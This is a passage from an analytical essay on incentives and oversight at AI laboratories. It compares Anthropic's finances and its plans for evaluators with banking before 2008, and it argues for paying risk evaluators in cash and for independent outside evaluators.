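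A company can also have reasons to gamble that are unrelated to how it pays its staff. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 13 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it is not in the position of a bank with 5 percent equity. But large fixed payments resemble debt in that they fall due even if the company decides to pause, and deferring staff shares for longer would not change that.

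Deferring insiders' shares will not make them more cautious if they are sincerely mistaken about the risks, because they will not mind waiting. Foote and colleagues wanted banks to be able to survive a 20 percent fall in house prices whatever bankers expected. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be to set limits before it trains a model, such as a list of capabilities that would automatically stop a release. Outsiders who did not share the company's assumptions would then need to check whether the model had reached those limits. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, which is a reason to set the limits early.

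Competition makes such limits hard to keep. McCoy and colleagues argued that strict mortgage lenders lost their place in the market to careless ones, and AI companies now make a similar argument about themselves. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Amodei's listing-day promise is compatible with this position if he meant only that the company will test each model for as long as necessary. The two could still conflict if testing took months and a rival did not wait.

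Companies that ask for rules may not want them. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has objected to a pause, saying that the United States cannot stop because China won't.

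If pay shapes what insiders believe, limits and outside information help only when the people interpreting them can be impartial. Some proposals would therefore change how laboratories pay the staff who assess risk.

### The case for paying risk evaluators in cash

Laboratories give staff much of their pay in shares, including those who help decide whether a new model is safe to release. An evaluator who concludes that a model is unsafe may therefore lower the value of her own shares. Critics propose paying risk evaluators entirely in cash.

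One concern about AI laboratories is that the evidence about AI risk is so ambiguous that an honest evaluator could talk herself into the convenient conclusion. This concern doesn't assume that evaluators would lie for money. The closest evidence from banking is the experiment in which Indian loan officers rated loans as safer when they were on a volume bonus. Applying that result to AI is an inference, because the loan officers were making quick decisions about small loans, and an evaluator whose own life may depend on the answer has a much stronger reason to get it right.

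One objection is that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose by it. An evaluator who tells her colleagues that they should all accept a lower share price would lose money along with them, and they may respect her more for it. Coxon's resignation attracted attention partly for this reason.

The objection is partly right, but it covers only the warnings that evaluators actually give. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and evaluators who own shares are slower to warn, whether or not the model is dangerous. The percentages in the first two rows are made up to show the trade-off.

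| | Evaluators with shares | Evaluators paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about a dangerous model | 60% | 90% |
| Warn about a safe model | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 77% | 50% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 4.3% | 1.2% |

Warnings from evaluators with shares are more credible here, but these evaluators miss four in ten dangerous models, while those without shares miss one in ten. A laboratory that would investigate any warning carefully should prefer evaluators without shares. One that ignores all but the most convincing warnings might do better with evaluators who hold shares, though fixing how it responds to warnings would be better still.

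Anthropic can now afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares, although a lack of cash was a fair reason to pay in shares when the company was younger. Paying 200 evaluators an extra $1.5 million a year each, the average stock pay at OpenAI, would cost $300 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the cash and investments Anthropic had before the listing.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Executives make the final decision about a release, and they usually hold the most shares. Researchers also move between safety work and building more capable models, and paying the two roles differently would discourage these moves. If laboratories removed shares from evaluators' pay without replacing them, talented people would have a reason to avoid the job. Evaluators would also need to sell the shares they already owned, and ideally any shares in other AI companies, since a warning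 about one company could lower the share prices of all of them.

Employees who plan to give away most of the money from their shares still have a stake in the share price, because it affects how much reaches charity. Some of them argue that the shares hardly affect them, and a pledge does remove the temptation to spend the money on themselves. But someone who cares deeply about a cause may find the amount it receives harder to ignore than her own wealth. Canelakes calculates that when Anthropic's share price fell from about $95 to $87.64, the value of its planned giving fell from $156 billion to $144 billion, excluding the founders' pledges.

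Paying evaluators in cash would not solve that problem. An evaluator who owned no shares would still have a reason to want a high share price if she hoped her colleagues' donations would save many lives. In this respect a laboratory full of altruists may be more prone to motivated belief than a bank, because its staff can want the company to grow without feeling greedy.

Another objection is that colleagues influence beliefs more than shares do. Some laboratory employees say that their friends, their status and the pleasure of being in the know affect their judgment much more than money does. They may be right, although people are poor judges of what influences them. In Bénabou's model, colleagues also account for much of the distortion in people's beliefs, but their influence is stronger when people cannot sell their shares. An evaluator paid in cash would still hear her colleagues' opinions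 every day, but she would have one less reason to agree with them.

Paying a small group of evaluators in cash is therefore worth trying. It is cheap and addresses an obvious conflict of interest, though nobody has shown how much that conflict distorts evaluations at AI laboratories.

### Evaluators from outside the company

Outsiders could avoid some of the pressures that employees face. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, people from other organizations who work inside the company and assess its safety. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that in October Anthropic still intended to accept them.

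Banks' experience suggests that outside review alone is not enough. Banks bought many loans that had failed Clayton Holdings' reviews and, according to Griffin, kept the results from investors. The rating agencies were also outsiders, but they depended on the banks for business.

By analogy, the value of embedded evaluators will depend on who pays them, whether they can publish what they find and whether a bad result can delay a release. If the laboratory chooses its evaluators and can quietly replace them, they will have much the same reason to be lenient as the rating agencies had. They may also hope to work for the company later, or own shares in it now that it is publicly traded.

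Anthropic has already tried to separate some of its oversight from its share price. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees would lose no money by choosing directors who would accept a costly delay. But the founders and employees have the most to lose from a lower share price, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing them together to overrule the trust. The founders alone have 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters.
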